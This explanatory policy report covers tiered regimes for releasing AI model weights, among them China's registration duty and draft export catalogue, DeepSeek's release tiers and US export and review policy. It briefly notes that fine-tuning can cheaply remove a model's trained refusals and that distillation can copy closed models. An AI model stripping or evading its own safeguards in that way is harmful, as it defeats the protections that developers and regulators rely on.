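# Tiered rules for releasing AI model weights: registration, domestic-only release and bans

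## What are open weights, and what would it mean to release them by tier?

Tiered release regulates the publication of AI models according to how sensitive each model is. A developer could publish a basic model freely or after a short filing, but would have to wait for a review before publishing a stronger one. Its most capable models could be released only within one country or not at all. In the summer of 2026, China and the United States were far apart on the idea. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes Beijing as converging on such a scheme. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had exempted downloadable models made by American companies from its voluntary review of frontier models, the most capable of their day.

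### What a downloader gets

A language model is a long calculation that turns a piece of text into a guess about what comes next. The weights are the numbers in that calculation. During training, a computer compares the model's guesses with real text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later guesses. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model with 1.5 billion weights, to predict the next word across 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The trained weights are saved as a set of files. These files and the model's published design are enough to run the model, and copying the files costs almost nothing compared with training the model.

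Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Training compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, but it only roughly tracks the model's ability.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which keeps the standard definition of open-source software, published a stricter definition for AI in October 2024. It requires developers to also publish the complete code and explain where the training data came from and how they processed them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) notes that few developers go that far. Someone who has only the weights can use and change a model but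 cannot rebuild it from scratch. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma) treats weights, data, code and documentation as separate parts, each of which a developer can open or close, and argues that simply dividing models into "open" and "closed" leads to bad policy. For release rules, though, the weights matter most because, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, access to them is the key to repurposing a model.

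The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Customers use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to computers the provider controls and get answers back.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model on any sufficiently powerful machine, including one with no internet connection, so private data never leave the building. Downloaders can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of their own. A firm might do this to teach a general model its own paperwork, but fine-tuning can also remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, at little cost and effort according to Özcan and colleagues. Downloaders can also copy the files and pass them on, changed or unchanged. An ordinary personal computer cannot run the largest models, but Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient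 of Generative AI Release*, observed that companies and public bodies were already building shared infrastructure to get around this limit.

### Why nobody can take a release back

Every download creates a complete copy that works independently of the original. If the developer deletes its own page, those copies and any copies made from them will still work. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models "come with no undo button". The developer could not list everyone who has the files to ask for them back. Meinhardt and colleagues found no central source that shows where open models end up, and had to rely on download counts, usage figures from some cloud services and the number of modified versions that people upload.

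A licence still binds in law after the weights are published, but to enforce it the developer has to find out about a breach and then find somebody it can sue. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, and Özcan and colleagues recount allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway. Some licences restrict very little. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer of open-weight models, publishes mainly under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute the files with few conditions.

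A closed model, unlike open weights, can be withdrawn after release, as an episode in June 2026 showed. It involved export control law, which requires a firm to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technologies to foreigners, mostly dual-use items that have both civilian and military uses. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* recounts that the United States has restricted exports of AI chips under both Biden and Trump, and that a rule proposed in January 2025 would have extended the controls to weights. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).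 Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It did so late that evening, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Had Anthropic published the weights a week earlier, the same order could have stopped it from sending out more copies but would not have affected those already abroad.

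Withdrawal is the most drastic of the controls that come with an API. A provider can also see who is using the model and for what, limit how many requests each customer makes, cut off a single customer, and filter out some questions and answers. All of these controls run on the provider's computers. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek now turns such filters off when it tests any model it means to publish, because they are not included with the weights. Downloaders do get the refusals that a developer trains into the model itself, but they can train them out again.

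Closed models can still be misused or copied. Solaiman notes that attackers can get harmful results from a system they can only query. A rival with API access can also copy some of a model's capabilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Sometimes the weights themselves leak. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman, they leaked within 12 days. Still, a provider that notices misuse of a hosted model can act to stop it, while the publisher of open weights mostly can't.

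### From no duty to a ban

A tiered scheme sorts models into classes, or release tiers, and applies one rule to each. There are five basic rules to choose from.

| Rule | Who must act, and before what | What the state can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | Nobody | Nothing |
| Registration | The developer files set information before it publishes | An incomplete filing, but not the model |
| Review or licence | The developer applies before it publishes, then waits for a decision | Publication, or publication without conditions |
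| Domestic-only release | The developer, hosting sites and downloaders keep the weights from going abroad, before any transfer | Transfer to users abroad |
| Ban on publication | The developer withholds the weights from the outset | Publication, in advance and for the whole class |

Suppose a company called Alder has finished three models. The small one sorts email on a phone. The mid-tier one writes useful software and is about as good as the best models already available to download. The frontier model matches the strongest closed systems.

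If the law imposes no duty, Alder can upload all three models this afternoon. Under registration, it can probably still do so once it has sent the agency the required information. Officials can return an incomplete form, but they cannot block the release because they think the frontier model is too dangerous. They would need another law to act on concerns raised by the filing.

Under review, Alder must apply to the agency and wait for it to approve the release, refuse it or set conditions. For frontier models of clear scientific value, Özcan and colleagues suggest a condition that only credentialed researchers may download them, much as the UK Biobank gives vetted scientists access to medical data. Solaiman is sceptical that restricting downloads works, because researchers share files within their own circles and the developer cannot monitor this, though she grants that the restriction still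 creates some obstacle.

If officials may review Alder's model but never block its release, the review is in effect registration with extra paperwork. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argues for this reason that mandatory safety reviews are ineffective unless models that fail are banned. The word "licence" can also wrongly suggest that officials have the power to refuse. An agency grants an automatic licence to every complete application of a stated kind, so Alder would have to wait for the licence, but nobody would assess the model's merits.

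Under domestic-only release, only users in Alder's own country can download the frontier model, so a university abroad cannot. Alder can no longer comply alone, because the site that hosts the files must check where its users are and every domestic downloader must not pass the files on. A rule about weights need not restrict foreigners' use of the model through an API, although the order to Anthropic shows that a government can target hosted access too.

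Under a ban on publication, the frontier model stays on Alder's servers and Alder sells access to it. Alder cannot apply for permission to publish the weights. If it objects, it has to argue that the model belongs in a lower tier or that the ban is unlawful.

A tiered scheme might require Alder to register the small model, submit the middle one for review and keep the frontier model within the country. A panel of Chinese legal scholars has suggested roughly this combination, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*.

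The ordering from light to strict is only approximate, because it depends on who is affected. The foreign university is denied the weights under both domestic-only release and a ban, while the domestic one is denied them only under a ban. An official who worries about foreign misuse may find domestic-only release much closer to full publication than it looks, because many people would have the weights and any of them could send them abroad.

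All the rules have to take effect before the upload, because little can be done afterwards. If an agency wrongly refuses Alder, it can change its mind next month, but if it wrongly approves the release, it can only be stricter about the next model. That is a reason for caution, but the agency still has to decide how cautious to be. Delay has drawbacks too, and refusing Alder achieves little if somebody else has already published an equally capable model.

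### Tiers that developers chose for themselves

Developers were grading their releases well before governments took an interest. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (another word for weights), because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped mainly to allow time for discussion. In May it published a version with 355 million parameters and named the approach "staged release", meaning that it would publish a family of models gradually and watch how people used each one before releasing the next. A version with 774 million followed in August, by which time OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November it published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reporting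 "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceding that larger language models had come out since August. OpenAI could not take back a version once it was published, but staging let it stop before releasing the next. Solaiman, then at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, later placed staged release on a scale of six options: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. She based the scale on what developers had done between 2018 and 2022, and in all six options the developer decides how much access to give.

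DeepSeek adopted its own tiers on December 3, 2026. Its policy compares each unreleased model with other developers' models and assigns it a tier separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek may publish a model in the lowest tier, L1, once it passes a safety assessment, because stronger open weights already exist, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. A model in L2 equals or beats the best open-weight models but falls short of the frontier, and it needs extra analysis and the approval of an internal ethics committee. For L2 models, DeepSeek also favours safeguards that keep working after publication and will consider releasing in stages, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. A model in L3 has reached the frontier, and DeepSeek will publish it only if the committee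 approves and an assessment finds a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines. Approval to offer a model online does not cover releasing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy resembles a licensing regime, but DeepSeek approves its own releases and can change the rules at any time.

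## What has China proposed, and what does it already require?

The requirement to register with China's Ministry of Commerce is the only part of China's plans that took effect immediately. According to state media, DeepSeek had already registered when it adopted its own release tiers in December 2026, less than two months after the rule was introduced. The list of AI technologies behind the requirement came out as a draft, and the three-tier scheme that drew attention abroad is a scholar's non-binding proposal.

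### Three tiers from a court's roundtable

In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court convened legal experts for a roundtable on open-source AI. One of them, Chen Bing of Nankai University, proposed dividing open-source technology into three classes, according to Cheung and Wang. For basic and general-purpose technology, developers would only file information with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would face substantive export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed, though developers might open some of it "within a strictly controlled scope".

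Many readers outside China saw a shorter version of the scheme in a Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In that version, the participants propose a simple filing for basic tools and security reviews for more advanced technologies, with the most sensitive frontier models "barred from public release or restricted to domestic use". The evidence that Chinese scholars have proposed domestic-only release is thinner than the coverage suggests, because Chen's wording for the top class, at least as Cheung and Wang translate it, doesn't mention a border. A "strictly controlled scope" could mean the whole of China, a dozen approved laboratories or a few state agencies. However, Reuters credits the scheme to the participants as a group, so another participant may have mentioned domestic use, and Cheung and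 Wang also refer to domestic use in their own summary.

Reuters' summary also omits the export controls in Chen's middle class. This matters because a developer who failed to get an export licence would struggle to publish the weights even at home, unless the hosting site could keep foreigners out. Chen puts "frontier" technology in the middle class, while Reuters puts the most sensitive frontier models in the top one. Under Chen's version, many of the strongest models would go through a review and might be approved.

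Huang Li, another scholar whom Cheung and Wang discuss, goes further and calls for a negative list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would cover any model that could help someone work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons, or whose published parameters could help someone find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Chen sorts technology by how much it matters to the state, whereas Huang's list depends on the harm a model could help someone do, so a modest biology model of no strategic interest might be on Huang's list while an excellent chip-design model might not. Huang's second criterion is also very broad, since finding bugs is part of ordinary software work and any strong coding model can do some of it.

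Several other Chinese legal scholars have argued for tiered rules in recent years. One of them, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led the group that drafted a Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, an academic draft for legislators to consult. In late July 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, began explaining the tiered approach to a general audience. Cheung and Wang concluded in August that the tiered approach had gained support but had not entered legislation.

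### The ministry consults the companies

Reuters, citing anonymous sources, reported in early July that Chinese officials had also discussed in private limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open. The Ministry of Commerce had held meetings over the previous month with leading technology firms, including Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and the state planning agency attended. Officials also raised new restrictions on who may fund AI start-ups, and the possibility of treating leaks and theft of AI technology as national security offences. The access limits might apply only to future models, and Reuters could not establish when or whether they would take effect.

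A Financial Times report later that month gave more detail about weights. According to a summary in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, the ministry, which oversees exports, had consulted companies about limiting foreign users' downloads of model weights and the transfer abroad of key training data. Foreign customers could still use the models as a service. These limits would be closer to domestic-only release than anything in Chen's proposal.

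At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, however, laboratory leaders told outsiders that they faced no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The report doubted that the consensus for open weights would last as long as the leaders expected. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, uploaded the full weights of its new Kimi K3 on July 27, a day ahead of schedule. Both accounts may be right, since companies could be consulted about future models without being pressed to close current ones.

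According to Reuters' sources, Chinese officials feared that Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that the United States had briefly put under export control, could exploit flaws in Chinese software and that Washington might use it against China. They also wanted to stop Chinese AI firms from moving abroad. In April the planning agency had ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, and in June the government tightened its rules on overseas deals. Since these worries were mostly not about people misusing Chinese weights, a government that held them might well restrict AI exports while seeing little danger in open release.

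### What the October draft would control

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). They invited comments on a revision of the country's catalogue of controlled technologies and, separately, ordered exporters to register while the revision is pending.

The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001 and now want to amend 商务部's *中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录* (2023). Nobody may export a technology on its prohibited list, and exporters need a licence for one on its restricted list. The 2023 version allows prohibitions for reasons including national security, the public interest and public morals, and leaves dual-use technologies to the separate export control system.

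The draft would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. It would prohibit 14 of them and restrict 26, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua on the ministry's explanation. The prohibited additions include technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would only be restricted, presumably because defenders need it as well as attackers. Under Huang's negative list, the same ability would be grounds for a ban.

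The thresholds for large models are in the draft's first annex, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets out item by item. A model would go on the restricted list if it met any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability has reached a "globally leading" level, which a note defines as the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

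Llama 3.1 405B falls well short of both thresholds, with about two-fifths of the compute and one-fifth of the parameters. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold, with 2.8 trillion according to 科技日报's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). A smaller model can still qualify through its ranking. In July 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 placed among the top three in the world on leading benchmarks, according to Shen's *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (2026). The ranking that counts is the one at the time of export, so a model ranked ninth in March might not need a licence by June if enough rivals had overtaken it.

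The same list would restrict advanced agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. The annex gives figures for these as well, such as 60 agents working at once and 200 tools. The list would also restrict the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below and technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips in one cluster.

The prohibited list covers AI systems according to their training data and use. The entry that Token Runner translates applies to models that developers train on China's "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law, and then offer as a service. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence and core government affairs. Zhao Qiuyan, a Chinese industry researcher, told the newspaper that "core large models"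 would be prohibited and "important" ones restricted, which sounds like a ranking by capability. Under the translated entry, though, a mediocre model could be banned because of its training data, and the best model in China could need only a licence if its developer used ordinary text from the web.

### How the route abroad changes the rule

How the draft treats a restricted model also depends on how the model reaches foreign users. The ministry's spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. The table applies this test to the cases the ministry has explained.

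| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the October draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
| In a lightweight version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| As technology already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| As a new open-source release | Automatic licence |
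| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| On other servers abroad, such as a customer's | Licence |

The exclusion for technology already public would cover the Kimi K3 weights, because Moonshot published them before the draft appeared. Moonshot would need a licence to release a successor of the same size. The ministry promises to grant such licences almost immediately. It promises the same to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad, have chips made abroad, do joint research with foreign resources or help set international standards.

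Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer from the previous section, is Chinese and its frontier model has passed one of the thresholds. Alder can sell API access to a German bank without a licence for the model. If it wants to install the model on the bank's own servers, it must apply for a licence and may have to wait for a decision. If it publishes the weights worldwide, it gets a licence automatically, and the bank can download the model the same day.

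Open release therefore gets one of the lightest treatments, even though nobody can reverse it. The ministry has not explained the exemptions this way, but they make more sense as a way to keep valuable know-how in China without damaging the country's position in open models than as protection against misuse. An installation for one foreign customer may bring engineers, training methods and unpublished code with it, whereas an open release includes only what the developer chooses to publish. But the people officials would most want to keep away from the weights could download them along with everybody else.

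The ministry's stated reasons mix the two aims. Its spokesperson warned that hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure and defence systems, and said that AI must stay under human control. The same statement promised to encourage open source. Global Times quoted Cui Fan, a trade scholar, on the need to protect China's economic and technological interests and stop others from "cherry-picking" its advanced technologies. Solar manufacturing is on the same list as AI, which suggests that industrial advantage was a major consideration. The ministry called the revision routine and denied aiming it at any country. But the revision came out during a fragile trade truce with the United States, and the trade specialist Wendy Cutler warned that Washington might retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology*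 (2026).

The draft is less strict than Chen's scheme for models below the thresholds, which need no filing, and much less strict for the middle tier. Chen wanted substantive export controls and a security assessment before anyone opened frontier technology, whereas the draft offers an automatic licence. Only the draft's prohibited list resembles his top class, and it covers a narrower and rather different set of systems.

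All of this could change in the final version. The ministry took comments from October 16 to November 15 and asked specifically about the thresholds, the automatic licences and the choice of technologies. Token Runner found neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue on the ministry's website on October 28.

### What exporters must do now

Before October, the Chinese rules that mattered most for AI applied to people who offer it as a service. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require providers to train on lawfully sourced data and to agree with users on their respective rights. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* describes a case that raised the question of how far this reaches with open models. The Hangzhou Internet Court held the operator of an image-generation platform liable after users made pictures of Ultraman, a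 Japanese superhero. The court stressed that the operator had adapted an open-source model, offered the result directly to the public and profited from it. A developer that only uploads weights does not adapt the model downstream, offer the result to the public or profit from it.

Announcement No. 48 does reach developers of weights. From October 16 until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone who wants to export a technology on the draft list must first register on the ministry's online system. Exports that had begun but were not complete on that date count too. 商务部 gives four situations that trigger the duty:

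1. The exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by assigning a patent.
2. The exporter licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. The owner or actual controller of technology in China changes to a foreign entity.
4. The ministry has required registration in some other case, by a notice or similar means.

The third means that a company sale can require registration even if no file leaves the country. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer cited by China Money Network, expected the registration requirement to affect cross-border investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers.

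The list does not mention open-source release, which probably falls under the second situation because an open licence permits people abroad to use the technology. The ministry could also have included it under the fourth. Whatever the legal basis, developers have registered open releases.

An exporter must report its identity, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the export. It may list several technologies on one form if they go to the same recipient at the same time, but otherwise it should generally file separately. These requirements suit a contract with a known buyer better than an upload that anyone may download.

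The announcement gives no grounds for officials to refuse a registration, and Token Runner states that registration is not a licence. The duty to register covers every technology in the annex, including those the draft would prohibit. An exporter could therefore apparently register one of the 14 technologies on the proposed prohibited list and send it abroad while the revision is pending, unless another law forbids it. Few companies would probably try this, since the government has clearly signalled its intentions.

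News coverage has sometimes confused the draft restrictions with the existing registration duty. The title of Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) suggests that the restrictions already applied, when only registration did. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls the first completed registrations an "approval", although the announcement describes no decision on a model's merits.

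Those first registrations came within a week. On October 22 Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading developer, had registered and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). The next evening MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange in a statement covering "several" models, some recently released and some still to come, as reported in 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The only evidence that DeepSeek registered is the state media report by Yuyuan Tantian.

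MiniMax's statement shows other developers that a company could register models before releasing them, and that registration could cover both publication and overseas licensing. Why MiniMax registered models that were already out is less clear. It may have counted continuing licences as unfinished exports, had so far offered some of the models only as a service, or preferred to be safe. 人民财讯's *MiniMax：完成若干模型的开源及海外授权使用所需商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026) noted that MiniMax shares closed more than 16% higher on October 23. Investors therefore seem to have been relaxed about the new rule, though the market closed before the company's statement came out and the rise may have had other causes.

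### Why Beijing has favoured open weights

Chinese developers turned to open weights partly out of need. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Rushing to respond, many Chinese laboratories built their early models on Meta's open ones, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

China is still short of computing power. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of American compute and was two years behind as a result. They add that AI spending in 2025 came to at least $350 billion at America's four largest technology firms and to less than $40 billion at the Chinese equivalents. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere help improve a model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes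 a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

Observers disagree about how well this has worked. Luong finds that Chinese laboratories have narrowed the gap with the best Western models, while Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has suggested that it may not have narrowed at all. The size of the gap matters for release rules because officials have less reason to worry about publishing a model when stronger ones exist elsewhere.

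Open weights also help China's chipmakers. Nvidia's advantage comes partly from CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. When a developer publishes weights, Huawei and other Chinese firms can tune their hardware to the model directly. Liang believes this is quickly reducing Nvidia's advantage, though he also said it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

Chinese officials also cite sovereignty. A ministry or bank that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad and may lose the service at any moment, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June. Chinese state users who hold the weights avoid both problems and can fine-tune the model on classified data. At the May roundtable, Gu Lingyun of Beijing University called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty", but also worried that nobody can recall or trace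 them once they are released.

Open models let China give aid to other countries at little cost. In July 2026, 29 countries signed on as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body through which China promises to help developing countries with AI. The October draft would also make technology exports to the organization's members easier. Zhang Huibin, a law professor, has argued that countries which adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. This is a prediction, and users who can modify the weights may keep the model and ignore the norms.

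The companies have their own commercial reasons for releasing weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that open release makes a company famous and that some of the attention leads to paid API use. He also thought Zhipu had to be open to enter the American market, because customers there would not trust its API. But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but sells Qwen 3 Max only as a service.

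Only some of these motives require foreign access. The government's own users and China's chipmakers need the weights inside China, so domestic-only release would serve them almost as well as full publication. The worldwide community of developers, the influence in poorer countries and the companies' publicity abroad all depend on foreigners being able to download the weights, so Beijing would give up these benefits if it limited its best models to domestic release.

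### An unsettled balance

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Some observers took Xi Jinping's speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 as settling the question in favor of openness, since he called on countries to "encourage open source and openness" and the releases continued. Webster disagrees because Xi's second point, after openness, was that AI must be secure and controllable, and Xi ended by urging better safeguards against loss of control. Xi had already declared in 2014 that development and security depend on each other, and China's main regulation on generative AI gives them equal emphasis. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a national AI plan of 2017, before anyone was publishing large language models.

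The Chinese state could easily have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently found the risk acceptable. Webster thinks fear of dissidents with powerful models is unlikely to change the Communist Party's mind, though outsiders often expect it to, because anyone trying to reach many people online in China must pass through identity checks and surveillance, whatever tools they use. Running the most capable models at full capacity can also take millions of dollars in hardware. An engineer at Zhipu similarly argued to Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to threaten China with its own models, and that the one country that does, the United States, already has better models.

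Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. Webster considers it entirely possible that they will prove decisive, but an analysis by the American and British governments had found that recent Chinese models lagged significantly in offensive ability. The engineer's argument would also weaken if Chinese models caught up, since it depends partly on America having stronger ones. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher, told Shen that China might then judge such models too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

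Webster wrote two months before Announcement No. 48, but the announcement fits his reading well. The draft keeps open release easy while making developers of the strongest models apply for a licence each time. If officials later decided that one of those models was too dangerous to publish, they could end the automatic treatment of open releases and start examining the applications they already receive.

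## How does the United States treat published weights?

No federal rule requires an American developer to get a licence, file anything or wait before publishing a model's weights. A Chinese developer of a very large model must already register and, under the October draft, would also need an automatic licence. US federal officials considered restrictions in 2024, 2025 and 2026, but they exempted published weights from the one general export rule on weights that they adopted, and they reportedly left open models out of the safety review they set up in 2026. Most of the proposals still under consideration concern models made in China.

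### The 2024 decision to monitor

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study powerful general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report in July 2024. One part of the report, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, compares three policies: restricting weights, monitoring models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or even promoting openness.

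The government could restrict the release of weights by banning wide distribution, controlling exports, requiring staged release or having an agency approve each model's licence terms beforehand. NTIA thought such measures might make it harder to misuse models trained on biological data, and might slow rival countries that build on American models. But they would also hinder outside researchers who examine models for flaws, and could drive investment and talent to more permissive countries. If those countries kept publishing weights, the risks would remain whatever America did. A size threshold could also miss real harms, since people were already making sexual images of children with models well below 10 billion parameters, the study's minimum size.

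NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting the models then available or to rule out restricting later ones. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, for example, had told the agency that no study had yet evaluated how much a model trained on virology literature would aid bioweapons development. NTIA therefore recommended monitoring, in which the government would collect evidence, judge it against thresholds and then act, if necessary by limiting access to weights.

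Nobody can recall published weights, so monitoring works better if officials also test closed models, which have usually been ahead. Those tests suggest what downloadable models may be able to do some months later. NTIA wanted information on both closed and downloadable models, but acknowledged that compulsory disclosure could burden small companies and expose trade secrets.

### An export rule that exempted publication

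In the last week of Biden's term, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the Framework for AI Diffusion. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created a control on weights, entry 4E091, which covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. China's ministries put the same figure in their draft 21 months later. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, according to *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. BIS would presume approval for a group of close allies and companies headquartered there, and denial for everyone else.

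Published weights were exempt because American export regulations do not cover "published" technology, meaning technology available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. BIS also judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were less advanced than the best closed ones. The exemption extended to most models derived from published ones. It made little difference in January 2025, since even Llama 3.1 405B fell well short of the threshold.

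Suppose Alder is American and its frontier model has passed the threshold. Under the Diffusion rule, Alder would ordinarily have needed a licence to install the weights on a bank's servers in Brazil, and BIS would probably have refused it. But Alder could have published the same weights worldwide without a licence, and the bank could have downloaded them. China's October draft also restricts publication less than private transfer. In both countries, a rule meant to keep a model from foreigners would therefore give its developer a reason to publish it.

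The rule never took full effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration began to rescind it and told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The department promised a replacement. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule that restores earlier licence requirements for chips and adds new ones for countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) describes the purpose as controlling remote access to advanced chips and servers. A developer may therefore face new limits on where it can train a model, but the published-technology exclusion still protects the release of the weights, and would do so even if BIS applied the old 4E091 entry.

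### A voluntary review of frontier models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' abilities in cyberattack and defence, and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered and, if it is, give the government early access to it.

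Early access can last up to 30 days. An earlier draft, which the White House rejected in May, allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The developer then releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and the public may not get it until some time later. This timetable suits developers of open weights less well than companies that host their own models and can give customers access in stages. Uploading the weights gives everyone access at once, though the developer could still show the government the model first.

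The order's definition of a covered model does not depend on whether the developer publishes the weights. The exemption for open models apparently comes from the framework, which the administration finished by its August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Staff from leading technology companies reviewed the framework at the White House on August 4. The next day, three people familiar with the framework told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*) that the vetting would not apply to open-source or open-weight models.

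It is unclear whether the exemption is limited to American companies. Hess describes it as covering open-weight models made by American companies, while Dahlkamp and colleagues mention no such limit. The difference may be small, because the framework focuses on leading American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and a Chinese company would be unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model to the NSA. It would matter more if the review became compulsory. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported on September 9 that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. The White House had not released it by the following day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

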